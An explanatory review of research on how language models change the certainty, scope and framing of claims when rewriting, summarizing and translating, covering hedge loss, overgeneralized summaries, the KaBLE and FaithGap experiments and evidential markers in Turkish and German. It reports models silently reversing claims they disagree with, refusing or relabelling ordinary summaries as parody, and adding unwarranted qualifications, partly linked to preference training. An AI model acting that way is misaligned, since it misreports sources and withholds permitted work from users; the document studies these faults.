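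The individual steps can be small. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept the first change. The changes also tended toward greater certainty. In the two models whose chains Belem and colleagues traced sentence by sentence, an X-ray sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely went back, while one that had become less certain was more likely to become more certain than the source later.

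The difference between the domains may be partly because the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the X-ray sample was chosen to be rich in hedges, and the two sets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. People also change a story when they retell it five times, but the experiment did not have people paraphrase X-ray reports in a chain for comparison.

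### Larger models and whole documents

The five models in the main experiment are mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues repeated the news task and the X-ray paraphrase with larger models from the same families as three of them. The table splits each rate by direction. The "less certain" figures are the total minus the upward shifts.

| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | X-ray, more certain | X-ray, less certain |
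|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In news rewriting, larger Claude models made fewer total errors and larger Gemini models made slightly fewer, but GPT's total didn't improve with size. The larger Claude models inflated fewer findings but weakened about as many as the smaller ones. The Claude and Gemini rows also mix size with version number, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a newer one. When writing news, the full GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. Its main error there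 is therefore frame addition, and a user who had heard only that models exaggerate would look for the wrong fault. On the X-ray sentences, the same model strongly favoured certainty, so the direction of a model's errors can change with the task.

The last experiment used 500 full research abstracts from 2020 and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Models paraphrased the abstracts and summarized each in one sentence, and they paraphrased or simplified the reports. In the abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source changed in certainty, and models strengthened claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they weakened them. In the X-ray reports, 2% to 5% changed, and the ratio of strengthened to weakened claims ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. The rates are lower than for single sentences partly because a whole report consists mostly of plain observations that contain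 no hedges.

The lean in the abstracts is the paper's most dramatic result and its least tested, because the judge for abstracts was not checked against edited pairs. Belem and colleagues checked the document judge on 160 edited pairs, but the pairs were all medical, and they used the same pairs to improve the judge's instructions, so the check isn't independent even for the X-ray reports.

### Findings that lose their limits

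A summary can overstate a finding without removing any hedging words. In one trial, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide was "superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This drops the weekly dose, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the past tense.

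The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 of them summaries of 100 full medical articles. They coded each source and each summary as "restricted" or "generalized". A text counted as generalized if any of its statements about results did at least one of these things:

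- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- It used the present tense, which suggests that the result holds now and not only in the sample.
- It recommended an action where the source only described a result.

Two coders applied the rules to the texts, and a third, who didn't know the texts' sources, recoded 100 of them. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). Raters agreed far less about certainty, presumably because judging it is more subjective than identifying tense and quantity, which are explicit in the text.

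The rules are clear, but they count some harmless changes as overgeneralizations. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity, and the summary counted as an overgeneralization. Top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so a model that usually summarizes in the present tense would score badly on them. However, the most frequent change was from a quantified statement to a generic one, which is harder to excuse.

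The fairest comparison between models uses the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten summarized. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
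| Llama | Llama 2 70B: 51 | Llama 3.3 70B: 89 |
| Claude | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek: 46 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralization rates of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 across three prompts. These rates are net of generalizations already in the abstracts. For Llama 3.3 with the simple prompt, 89 generalized summaries minus 20 generalized abstracts gives 69%. The net rates are close to the share of summaries that broadened a claim, because the newer models narrowed a broad claim in only 2 to 5 of every 100 summaries.

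Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models did worse. The Llama pair is the best evidence for this, since both versions were run through the same kind of access at the same setting and the count rose from 51 to 89. The GPT series fits the trend less well, because ChatGPT-4.5, the newest version, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. They single out Claude for not differing significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the count from 20 to 40, and with a hundred abstracts a lack of significance is weak reassurance. They tested the newer group in March 2025, and later models have since superseded all ten, so the trend covers only older models.

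Losing a hedge and losing scope both leave the reader with a stronger claim than the source made. Losing a hedge turns "possibly p" into "p", which presents the same statement with more confidence. Losing scope turns "the drug helped the patients in this trial for 26 weeks" into "the drug helps patients like these", which is a different, broader statement made with the same confidence.

Certainty and scope can move in opposite directions. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the overbroad summaries often contained "suggests" or "may". "The drug may help young people with diabetes" sounds less certain than the trial's own conclusion but covers more people. A certainty judge could mark it as weakened while a coder of scope marks it as overgeneralized, so percentages from the two studies can't be added together or ranked. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, though, because "in adults who already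 take insulin" works much like an "if" clause. When a summary recommends a treatment, leaving out that phrase has the same effect as leaving out a condition.

### How people compare

People also exaggerate findings. According to Belem and colleagues, earlier studies of press releases, science news and social media suggest that around 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated when reported to the public. Scientists also exaggerate in their own papers. Of the 100 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from *Nature*, *Science* and two other multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, so the models had little room to generalize further.

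When Belem and colleagues ran their judge on the human news sentences in SPICED, it detected a change of certainty in 23.9%, much lower than the rate for any model's news rewrites. They call this a check on the size of the effect, not a controlled comparison. The models were given one sentence and told to rewrite it, while the journalists may have read the whole paper or talked to the researchers, and they worked to an editor's goals. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

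The choice of pairs may also make the journalists look better than they were. Belem and colleagues kept only pairs that readers had rated at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding. A news sentence that badly distorted its finding could have scored lower and been excluded, while every model rewrite was included.

Peters and Chin-Yee had a closer comparison, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published human summaries of the same 100 articles. The odds ratio for generalized conclusions in model summaries compared with human ones was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This doesn't mean "five times as likely", because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, about 76% of the model summaries would have, which is less than twice as many. The figure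 also pools models whose individual odds ratios range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

The digest's summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves, so careful people can summarize research faithfully. But specialists write the digest for other specialists. A university press office has more reason to oversell findings, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would do worse than a press office.

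### Newer models and other kinds of writing

Models released after early 2025 also make overbroad claims. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They extracted each report's main conclusions and had a model score each one from 1 to 5 against evidence from the cited documents. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence allows. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 reached that score, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

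One recurring error was the one Peters and Chin-Yee describe, in which a result from one experimental setting is presented as a general truth. But the score combines lost scope, lost hedges and ignored counter-evidence, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes. It is also somewhat severe, since a human annotator gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high. Singha Roy and colleagues did not score any reports by people, who also have to simplify when they combine dozens of papers.

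By contrast, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6-astra often added unsupported qualifications when revising scientific text. The researchers asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that each would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that had no support in the original paragraph, such as a remark that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. In paragraphs analysing results, the original text had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08, and GPT-6-astra's had 1.30. Across all paragraphs, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, which the other models almost never did.

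This is frame addition in current models, and it depends largely on the request. When asked only to polish, no model added qualifications beyond the level of the originals. Models did add them when asked for scientific accuracy, and GPT-6-astra added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The same pattern held over repeated rewrites. GPT-5.6-sol retracted 18% of the authors' claims after reviewing and revising its own text once, but almost none after three rounds of polishing. The main measure counts added qualifications, so it can't show whether polishing removed the authors' own hedges. The results therefore don't contradict the inflation found in paraphrases.

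Some of the added doubt was warranted. Two doctoral students checked a set of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. Both thought it had changed 48 claims, and they agreed that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The extra qualifications were less often warranted. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Even a warranted retraction departs from what the authors wrote. That is fine when they asked for criticism, but in a summary it would attribute to them a doubt they never expressed.

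Even when asked only to correct grammar, a model can change a claim's status. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of 86 essays with revisions by three models. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked for grammar edits only, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps", added a condition about efficient implementation, and wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

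The experiment measured shifts in meaning, vocabulary and tone rather than certainty, so it is related work and not a replication. In a second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on money and happiness. The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher among people who let a model write most of the essay than among people who wrote without one. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

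Published writing gives weaker evidence. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after the spread of language models, hedges in abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This drop is consistent with models removing caution as they polish text, but equally with researchers becoming bolder for other reasons.

### Length, newspaper style and training

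Hedges take up space, so shortening explains some of the inflation in certainty, but clearly not all of it. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. However, news rewriting still raised certainty after they adjusted for length. When they kept only rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still strengthened about 45% to 55% of the news sentences. This makes sense, because replacing "suggests" with "proves" doesn't make a sentence shorter.

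Some of a paper's caution may already be missing from the text a model is given to summarize. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. Research agents often see even less than an abstract. In the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, GPT Luna 5.6 had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Supplying the full documents reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions only modestly, from 29% to 23% for GPT Luna and from 61% to 51% for Claude Sonnet.

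In the news task, the models may have applied a style learned from newspaper reports of discoveries to findings that were still tentative. The two models that wrote most like journalists, Claude Haiku and Gemini, also had the highest rates of changed certainty, and Claude's rate was 27 points higher for news than for paraphrase. But both models changed the certainty of roughly half the findings or more even when they weren't asked for news. And if the 23.9% rate for human-written news is even roughly right, the models changed certainty much more often than the journalists they are supposed to have imitated.

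Models may also drop scope because they don't treat a generic as a stronger claim. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models gave generic scientific claims higher ratings than lay readers or scientists did. A model that treats "the drug improves control" as well supported may be less likely to produce the longer sentence about 26 weeks. This explanation is tentative because the ratings come from a separate task, not from summarizing.

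Both main papers suggest post-training as an explanation, but neither tests it. People who rate answers may prefer decisive ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering in which a preference for words that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human preferences, and in which raters and the reward models that imitate them gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee add that ChatGPT-4.5, released as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. They take this as a sign that less finished models are less affected, but one model with an unknown training history is too little evidence for that. A proper test would give the same sentences to one model before and after post-training.

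The simple version of this explanation is hard to keep because recent GPT models have also been through post-training, yet when asked to check a text they become less decisive than its authors. Liao and colleagues can't say which part of training is responsible, but they did test what automatic raters reward. When a model removed only the unsupported qualifications from the revised paragraphs, the overall score from two reviewing models fell by 0.82 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Some of that drop may come from lost content, since the cuts also shortened the text. Still, training on scores like these would teach a model to hedge. Preference training could plausibly push certainty in either direction, depending on what the raters are asked to look for.

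## Experiments in which the model disagrees with what it reports

Language models often have to report claims they disagree with, because people ask them to summarize posts, leaflets and statements that contain falsehoods. The rewriting experiments used real scientific findings and X-ray observations, which probably gave the models little to disagree with. Other researchers have used plainly false claims to test whether a model's own belief interferes with reporting what somebody else asserts. "Belief" here means the answer a model tends to give when asked directly whether a claim is true.

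### Asking a model what the user believes

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that test whether a model distinguishes facts, beliefs and knowledge. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" In one item, p is the false claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The correct answer is yes, because the question is about what the speaker believes, not whether the claim is true. GPT-4o instead disputed the link with arthritis.

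The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tests 24 models, up from 15, and reports that all of them had trouble acknowledging a user's false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Developers have since replaced both models.

The models also reported false beliefs less accurately when the belief was the user's than when it was a third person's. In the 2024 version, they averaged 54.4% on users' false beliefs and 80.7% on third persons' false beliefs. On users' true beliefs, they averaged 92.1%.

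### Another way to hear the question

People rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe, so a cooperative listener will probably take the question to mean "Am I right?" On that reading, "No, that's a myth" is a helpful answer, but it counts as wrong on KaBLE.

The accuracy figures fit this objection well. "Yes" is correct on either reading when the belief is true, so a high score there doesn't show which reading the model used. The two readings require opposite answers only when the belief is false. A model that understood the words perfectly but took about a third of the questions to mean "Am I right?" would show roughly the 33.8-point drop seen in GPT-4o. The objection also explains the third-person results, because someone who asks what James believes is less likely to be asking whether their own opinion is right.

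Some press coverage described the test the same way. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the models "failed to correct the false belief". A model that corrected every user would do well by that description, but the benchmark gives the point for confirming that the speaker holds the belief. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) is closer to the scoring rule. It warns that models may not reliably "acknowledge" a user's incorrect beliefs.

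KaBLE makes some allowance for what a question implies. For the variant "Do I really believe that p?", it also accepts the answer that this can't be determined, presumably because "really" invites doubt about the speaker's sincerity. It makes no such allowance for the plain question.

A separate experiment suggests that models can distinguish saying a sentence from claiming that it is true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves can be true at once, but asserting them together is odd, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The oddness disappears if a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. In that setting, the share of models' answers that accepted the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before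 answering and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the classroom setting alone explains little of the change.

Errors on KaBLE therefore don't necessarily mean that models can't separate what a speaker says from what is true. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models reasoned about the speaker to get their answers. In some models, more than 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name, which suggests they were recalling a textbook puzzle. The ability they showed on that puzzle may not carry over to a leaflet about vaccines.

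KaBLE alone can't show how much of the problem comes from the model's disagreement with what it reports and how much comes from the oddness of the question. A better test would make clear that the user wants a report of what somebody else wrote.

### The same document with a different claim

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, with an average of 264 words per document. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study, and the two documents in a pair differ only in that claim. In one pair, the first document's study concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which reduces the risk of sudden infant death, and the second's concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs. They call a document "confirming" if the model should agree with its claim and "opposing" if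 it should disagree. They sorted the claims by whether they are true or widely accepted, so the model's disagreement is mostly assumed, though the assumption is safe for claims such as that the Earth is flat.

Each of 22 models and training versions summarized every document in one sentence. A model judge then sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples below are invented summaries of a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

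| Output type | Example | Counted as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: This contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A large study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A large study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
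| Appended correction | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | In this parody of a research announcement, the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

Hedging and reframing both add a frame. Hedging presents a confirmed result as only a claim, and reframing presents a report as fiction. Silent reversal keeps the original frame but changes the statement inside it, so the reader sees no sign of the change.

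The FaithGap score is the percentage of faithful summaries for confirming documents minus the percentage for opposing ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this is 99.0 − 66.7 = 32.3 percentage points. A model that reported claims equally well whether or not it agreed with them would score zero. All 22 models scored above zero, from 3.8 to 32.3. The next table shows six of them, with the gap also broken down by topic. In the model names, 8B and 70B mean 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

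| Model | Confirming (%) | Opposing (%) | Gap | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and maths | Gap, contested topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, early version without safety data | 94.5 | 90.7 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
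| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |

The safety topics are misinformation about health and science, and stereotypes about groups of people. The contested topics are political, historical and open scientific questions. Zahraei and colleagues included these as a control. They expected no gap because a model should have no firm belief about them, and they found almost none.

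However, the control may include claims that models also reject. One sample claim is that the Armenian genocide is a disputed claim "exaggerated for political purposes", which a well-informed model would presumably reject as firmly as a false vaccine claim. If models reported such claims as written, then disagreement alone doesn't cause the errors, and the topic or the wording matters too.

The pragmatic objection to KaBLE is much weaker here, because someone who asks for a summary of a document is not naturally asking for it to be checked. Zahraei and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked what the study concluded and told the model to report only what the document says. With this prompt, GPT-4o's gap was 24.0 points and Claude's was 29.2, although DeepSeek-V3's fell to 4.4. When they asked for the conclusion exactly as the document stated it, Claude's gap rose to 45.4 points, the largest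 they measured.

### What the judge penalizes

Five annotators labelled 100 summaries, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched the judge's every time. But this shows only that the annotators and the judge applied the rules the same way, and some of the rules are questionable.

The instructions count "according to the document" as a distancing phrase, so a summary could fail for using it, even though the phrase identifies the source of the claim. The instructions also allow a summary to leave out institutions and methods, so one that stated as fact that the Sun orbits the Earth might pass. The test is therefore strict about summaries that add a frame but could miss those that drop one.

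The rules aren't entirely consistent, either. In the judge's examples, changing "confirmed" to "claims" makes a summary unfaithful, but a summary that uses "claims" and adds a bracketed note is faithful. The gap between the two documents in a pair is more reliable than the individual percentages, because the judge applies the same rules to both. A model that always wrote "according to the document" would lose points on both and still have a gap near zero.

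The score also treats all errors alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 70B version of Tulu-3 after preference training have almost the same gap, 32.3 and 31.2 points, but make different errors. Claude refused to summarize 19.4% of the opposing documents, which accounts for more than half of its failures. Without those refusals, its gap would be about 13 points. The Tulu model silently reversed 23.9% of the opposing documents. A refusal is annoying but obvious, whereas a silent reversal can convince a reader that a dangerous leaflet gives good advice.

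### The effect of preference training

Tulu-3 is useful for finding out where the reversals come from because its developers released versions from several stages of post-training. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

For the 70B model, the overall gap rose from 4.2 points before DPO to 31.2 after it. On opposing documents about safety topics, the changes were:

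| Output on safety topics | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9 | 36.3 |
| Hedging | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Silent reversal | 6.2 | 46.9 |

Preference training made this model hedge slightly more, but mostly it replaced faithful reports with reversals. The 8B model changed in the same way, and its silent reversals rose from 10.1% to 37.8%. A final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers did little to undo this in either model.

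Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn from the preference data that passing on an objectionable claim is worse than summarizing badly. To test this, they repeated the training of an 8B model without the examples that a classifier had linked to safety. After DPO, the gap on safety topics was 32.9 points, compared with 40.4 when they kept those examples. They conclude that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics. The experiment supports some effect of safety training, but about four fifths of the gap remained without those examples. The classifier may have missed some of them, or models may learn much the same preference from ordinary preference data.

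They also gave the Tulu reward model, which scores answers during training, pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. It scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of the pairs on safety topics and 97.4% of those on contested topics, so it did not simply reward distortion. On a second set of pairs, taken from real model outputs, it showed no significant preference on safety topics. But with false everyday facts, it scored the faithful answer higher in only 23.1% of pairs. Raters usually want an assistant to say that the Earth orbits the Sun, and a reward model trained on their choices may favor that answer even in a summary of a text that says otherwise.

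Model size also affects the gap, but larger models don't always have larger gaps. The gap more than tripled between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, but in Tulu-3 before DPO, the larger model had the smaller gap, 4.2 points compared with 6.3. Larger models may know more about what is false, but that knowledge seems to distort their summaries mainly after preference training.

### When the model reasons first

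Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step about what a document claims before summarizing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then summarized only 10.3% of the opposing documents faithfully, down from 66.7%. On safety topics, it recast 57.5% of them as something other than a factual report, such as a parody or a thought experiment. No other model did this to more than 7.5%. In one case, Claude described a document containing an anti-Muslim stereotype as "a fabricated and misleading text".

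The suspicion also extended to documents whose claims were true. Claude's rate of faithful summaries for confirming documents fell from 99.0% to 42.4%, so its gap barely changed, at 32.1 points. Anyone looking only at the gap would conclude that reasoning had made no difference.

Claude had some basis for its suspicion. The researchers did fabricate the documents, and no real consortium of institutions publishes a study to confirm the value of a simple integral. But a summary that calls a document a parody presents a guess about its origin as part of its content. This is the strongest form of frame addition, because a reader who trusts the summary will dismiss the whole document, including anything true in it.

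Claude's and GPT-4o's written reasoning led to wrong summaries in different ways. In 65.1% of its reasoning about opposing documents, Claude wrote that the source was misinformation, satire or otherwise untrustworthy, and gave this as a reason not to report the claim. GPT-4o's most common fault was to discuss the document's structure or method and then change the claim without mentioning it. Someone checking the reasoning would see Claude's objection but would find nothing unusual in GPT-4o's reasoning.

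Other models responded differently to the same instruction. The gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B but shrank from 31.2 to 26.1 for the DPO-trained Tulu-3 70B, whose silent reversals on safety topics also fell from 46.9% to 22.3%. Reasoning can lead a model to dispute the source, but it can also lead the model to read the source more carefully.

### Real posts about health

The documents in the pairs are deliberately authoritative. To test more ordinary writing, Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The judge marked 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries as unfaithful, depending on the model. But it found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses, and hedging was the most common error in direct summaries.

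The writing may explain part of the difference, since a post that mentions a remedy in passing gives a model less to contradict than a study that presents the remedy as proven. Hedging is also easier to defend here, because "The poster claims that the remedy works" fairly describes an anonymous post. And since these posts have no matching versions with true claims, the experiment can't separate disagreement from a general habit of writing "claims". Asking the models to reason first reduced the average unfaithful share from 40.9% to 30.5%, whereas with the longer documents it increased the share for Claude and Llama 70B.

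These posts are closer to what people ask models to summarize, so the rates of silent reversal in the paired documents probably overstate the danger in everyday use. Those rates are most relevant to sources that look official, such as a forged study or a professional-looking leaflet.

### Where to put the warning

Suppose a parent asks an assistant to summarize a leaflet that tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. A summary that repeats this advice without comment could contribute to a baby's death. It is reasonable to think the assistant should warn the parent if it can identify the advice as dangerous, even though the parent asked only for a summary.

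Zahraei and colleagues accept the warning but want it kept separate from the summary. They distinguish requests for what a source says from requests for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, and think a model should intervene when asked for advice. The parent's request is hard to classify because the parent asks what the leaflet says but may act on the answer.

If the model silently reversed the leaflet's advice, the summary would happen to protect this parent, but it would mislead a health official who was collecting dangerous leaflets, or a grandparent who wanted to know why the parents had changed the baby's position. Both would conclude that the leaflet gave the standard advice. The official and the parent can send identical requests, so the model can't safely choose a summary that serves only one of them.

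A separate note serves both. It also limits the damage when the model is wrong, which matters because Claude treated many true claims as suspect when it reasoned first. The reader can compare a mistaken warning in a note with an accurate account of the source, but can't do that if the model has rewritten the claim.

"The leaflet wrongly tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs" is harder to call a failure. The reader learns what the leaflet recommends and that the advice is bad, though not who judged it wrong. Anyone who copies the sentence also copies the warning, whereas a note underneath is easy to lose. A warning in the same sentence may therefore be safer in a summary that other people or programs will reuse. It should at least be counted separately from a summary that silently reverses the leaflet's advice.

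The test asked for one sentence, which made separate warnings difficult. Some models added them anyway, including Gemma-3 27B, which did so for 24.4% of the opposing documents on safety topics. When a prompt told the smaller Gemma-3 12B to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own, it stopped adding notes but often changed the report instead. Its rate of faithful summaries for stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

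### Belief and ordinary scientific findings

If disagreement distorts summaries, a model might also strengthen the scientific findings it accepts and weaken those it doubts. Belem and colleagues tested this on the findings from their rewriting experiments. For each finding, they asked the model whether it supported the claim and how certain it was, and combined the answers into a single score. They compared this score with how much the model raised or lowered the finding's certainty when rewriting it.

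The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about −0.1, where 1 means that the two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 45 of every 100 pairs of findings in the same order and 55 in the opposite order. If belief were the main cause of the changes, the correlation should be clearly positive, so the tendency to inflate certainty in ordinary rewriting needs another explanation.

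This is consistent with the FaithGap results, because the two experiments cover different ranges of belief. Models accept most published findings or have no strong view about them. Zahraei and colleagues chose claims that models should firmly reject, and when they used contested claims instead, the gap nearly vanished. Belief may have little effect unless a claim is plainly false or offensive, in which case the effect may be large. A correlation across ordinary findings could easily miss such a threshold.

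In ordinary rewriting, most models tended to make claims sound more certain than they were in the source. But when the models disagreed with a source, they hedged, relabelled or reversed the claim, or refused to report it. Adding hedges wouldn't correct a reversed claim.

Neither experiment tests whether a model drops hedges from claims because it agrees with them. Zahraei and colleagues' confirming documents already present their claims as confirmed, so the model could hardly state them more strongly. A direct test would compare how often the model drops hedges from claims it firmly accepts and from equally hedged claims it firmly rejects.

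## Hearsay and conditionals in translation

A model can reuse every frame marker in the source when it rewrites English text in English, but it often can't when translating, because languages mark frames in different places. A frame that one language marks with a verb ending may need a whole phrase in another, and a translator who renders only the verb's basic meaning and tense loses the frame.

In her book *Evidentiality* (2004), the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald describes the most demanding systems for marking the source of a statement. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) draws on her point that in many languages speakers can't state something without also marking whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Kwon imitates these obligatory systems in an agent's notes by giving each claim a labelled field for its source.

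### A Turkish suffix and a German verb form

Turkish has two common past-tense suffixes, which linguists write as -DI and -mIş. The capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the rest of the word. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, illustrate them with this pair:

| Turkish | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmet Ali'yi gör-dü. | Ahmet Ali (object) see-past, direct | Ahmet saw Ali, and the speaker witnessed it. |
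| Ahmet Ali'yi gör-müş. | Ahmet Ali (object) see-past, indirect | Ahmet saw Ali, as the speaker has heard or worked out. |

"Ahmet saw Ali" gets the people, the verb and the tense right in both cases, but as a translation of the second sentence it turns hearsay or inference into plain fact. "Reportedly" fixes this if somebody told the speaker, but it is wrong if the speaker worked it out from two coffee cups on Ali's table. "Apparently" covers both possibilities, so it is safer when the context doesn't show which one applies.

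German has a verb form for reports, the Konjunktiv I or reporting subjunctive. *Unit 14* of the University of Wisconsin's *A Foundation Course in Reading German* (2014) gives an example in which a journal has reported on an expedition. The next sentence is "Die Gase aus der Höhle seien giftig", literally "the gases from the cave be poisonous". Only *seien*, the reporting form of *sind* ("are"), shows that the claim is the journal's. In English, "The gases from the cave are poisonous" would be the writer's own claim, so the textbook's translation adds "According to the report". In longer passages, a German writer can name the speaker once and then rely on the verb form for several sentences, but an English translator needs to remind readers every so often that the claims are the speaker's.

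Human translators have the same difficulty. *Indirekte Rede oder Autorentext?* (2016), a study of published translations from German into Norwegian, points out that Norwegian has no such verb form for an independent sentence. Kozera-Sławomirska, in *Эвиденциальность в турецко-русском сопоставительном освещении*, compared passages of an Orhan Pamuk novel with their Russian translation and found that the Russian dropped the meaning of the -mIş forms or conveyed only part of it. Models therefore probably learn from some published translations that have already lost the frame.

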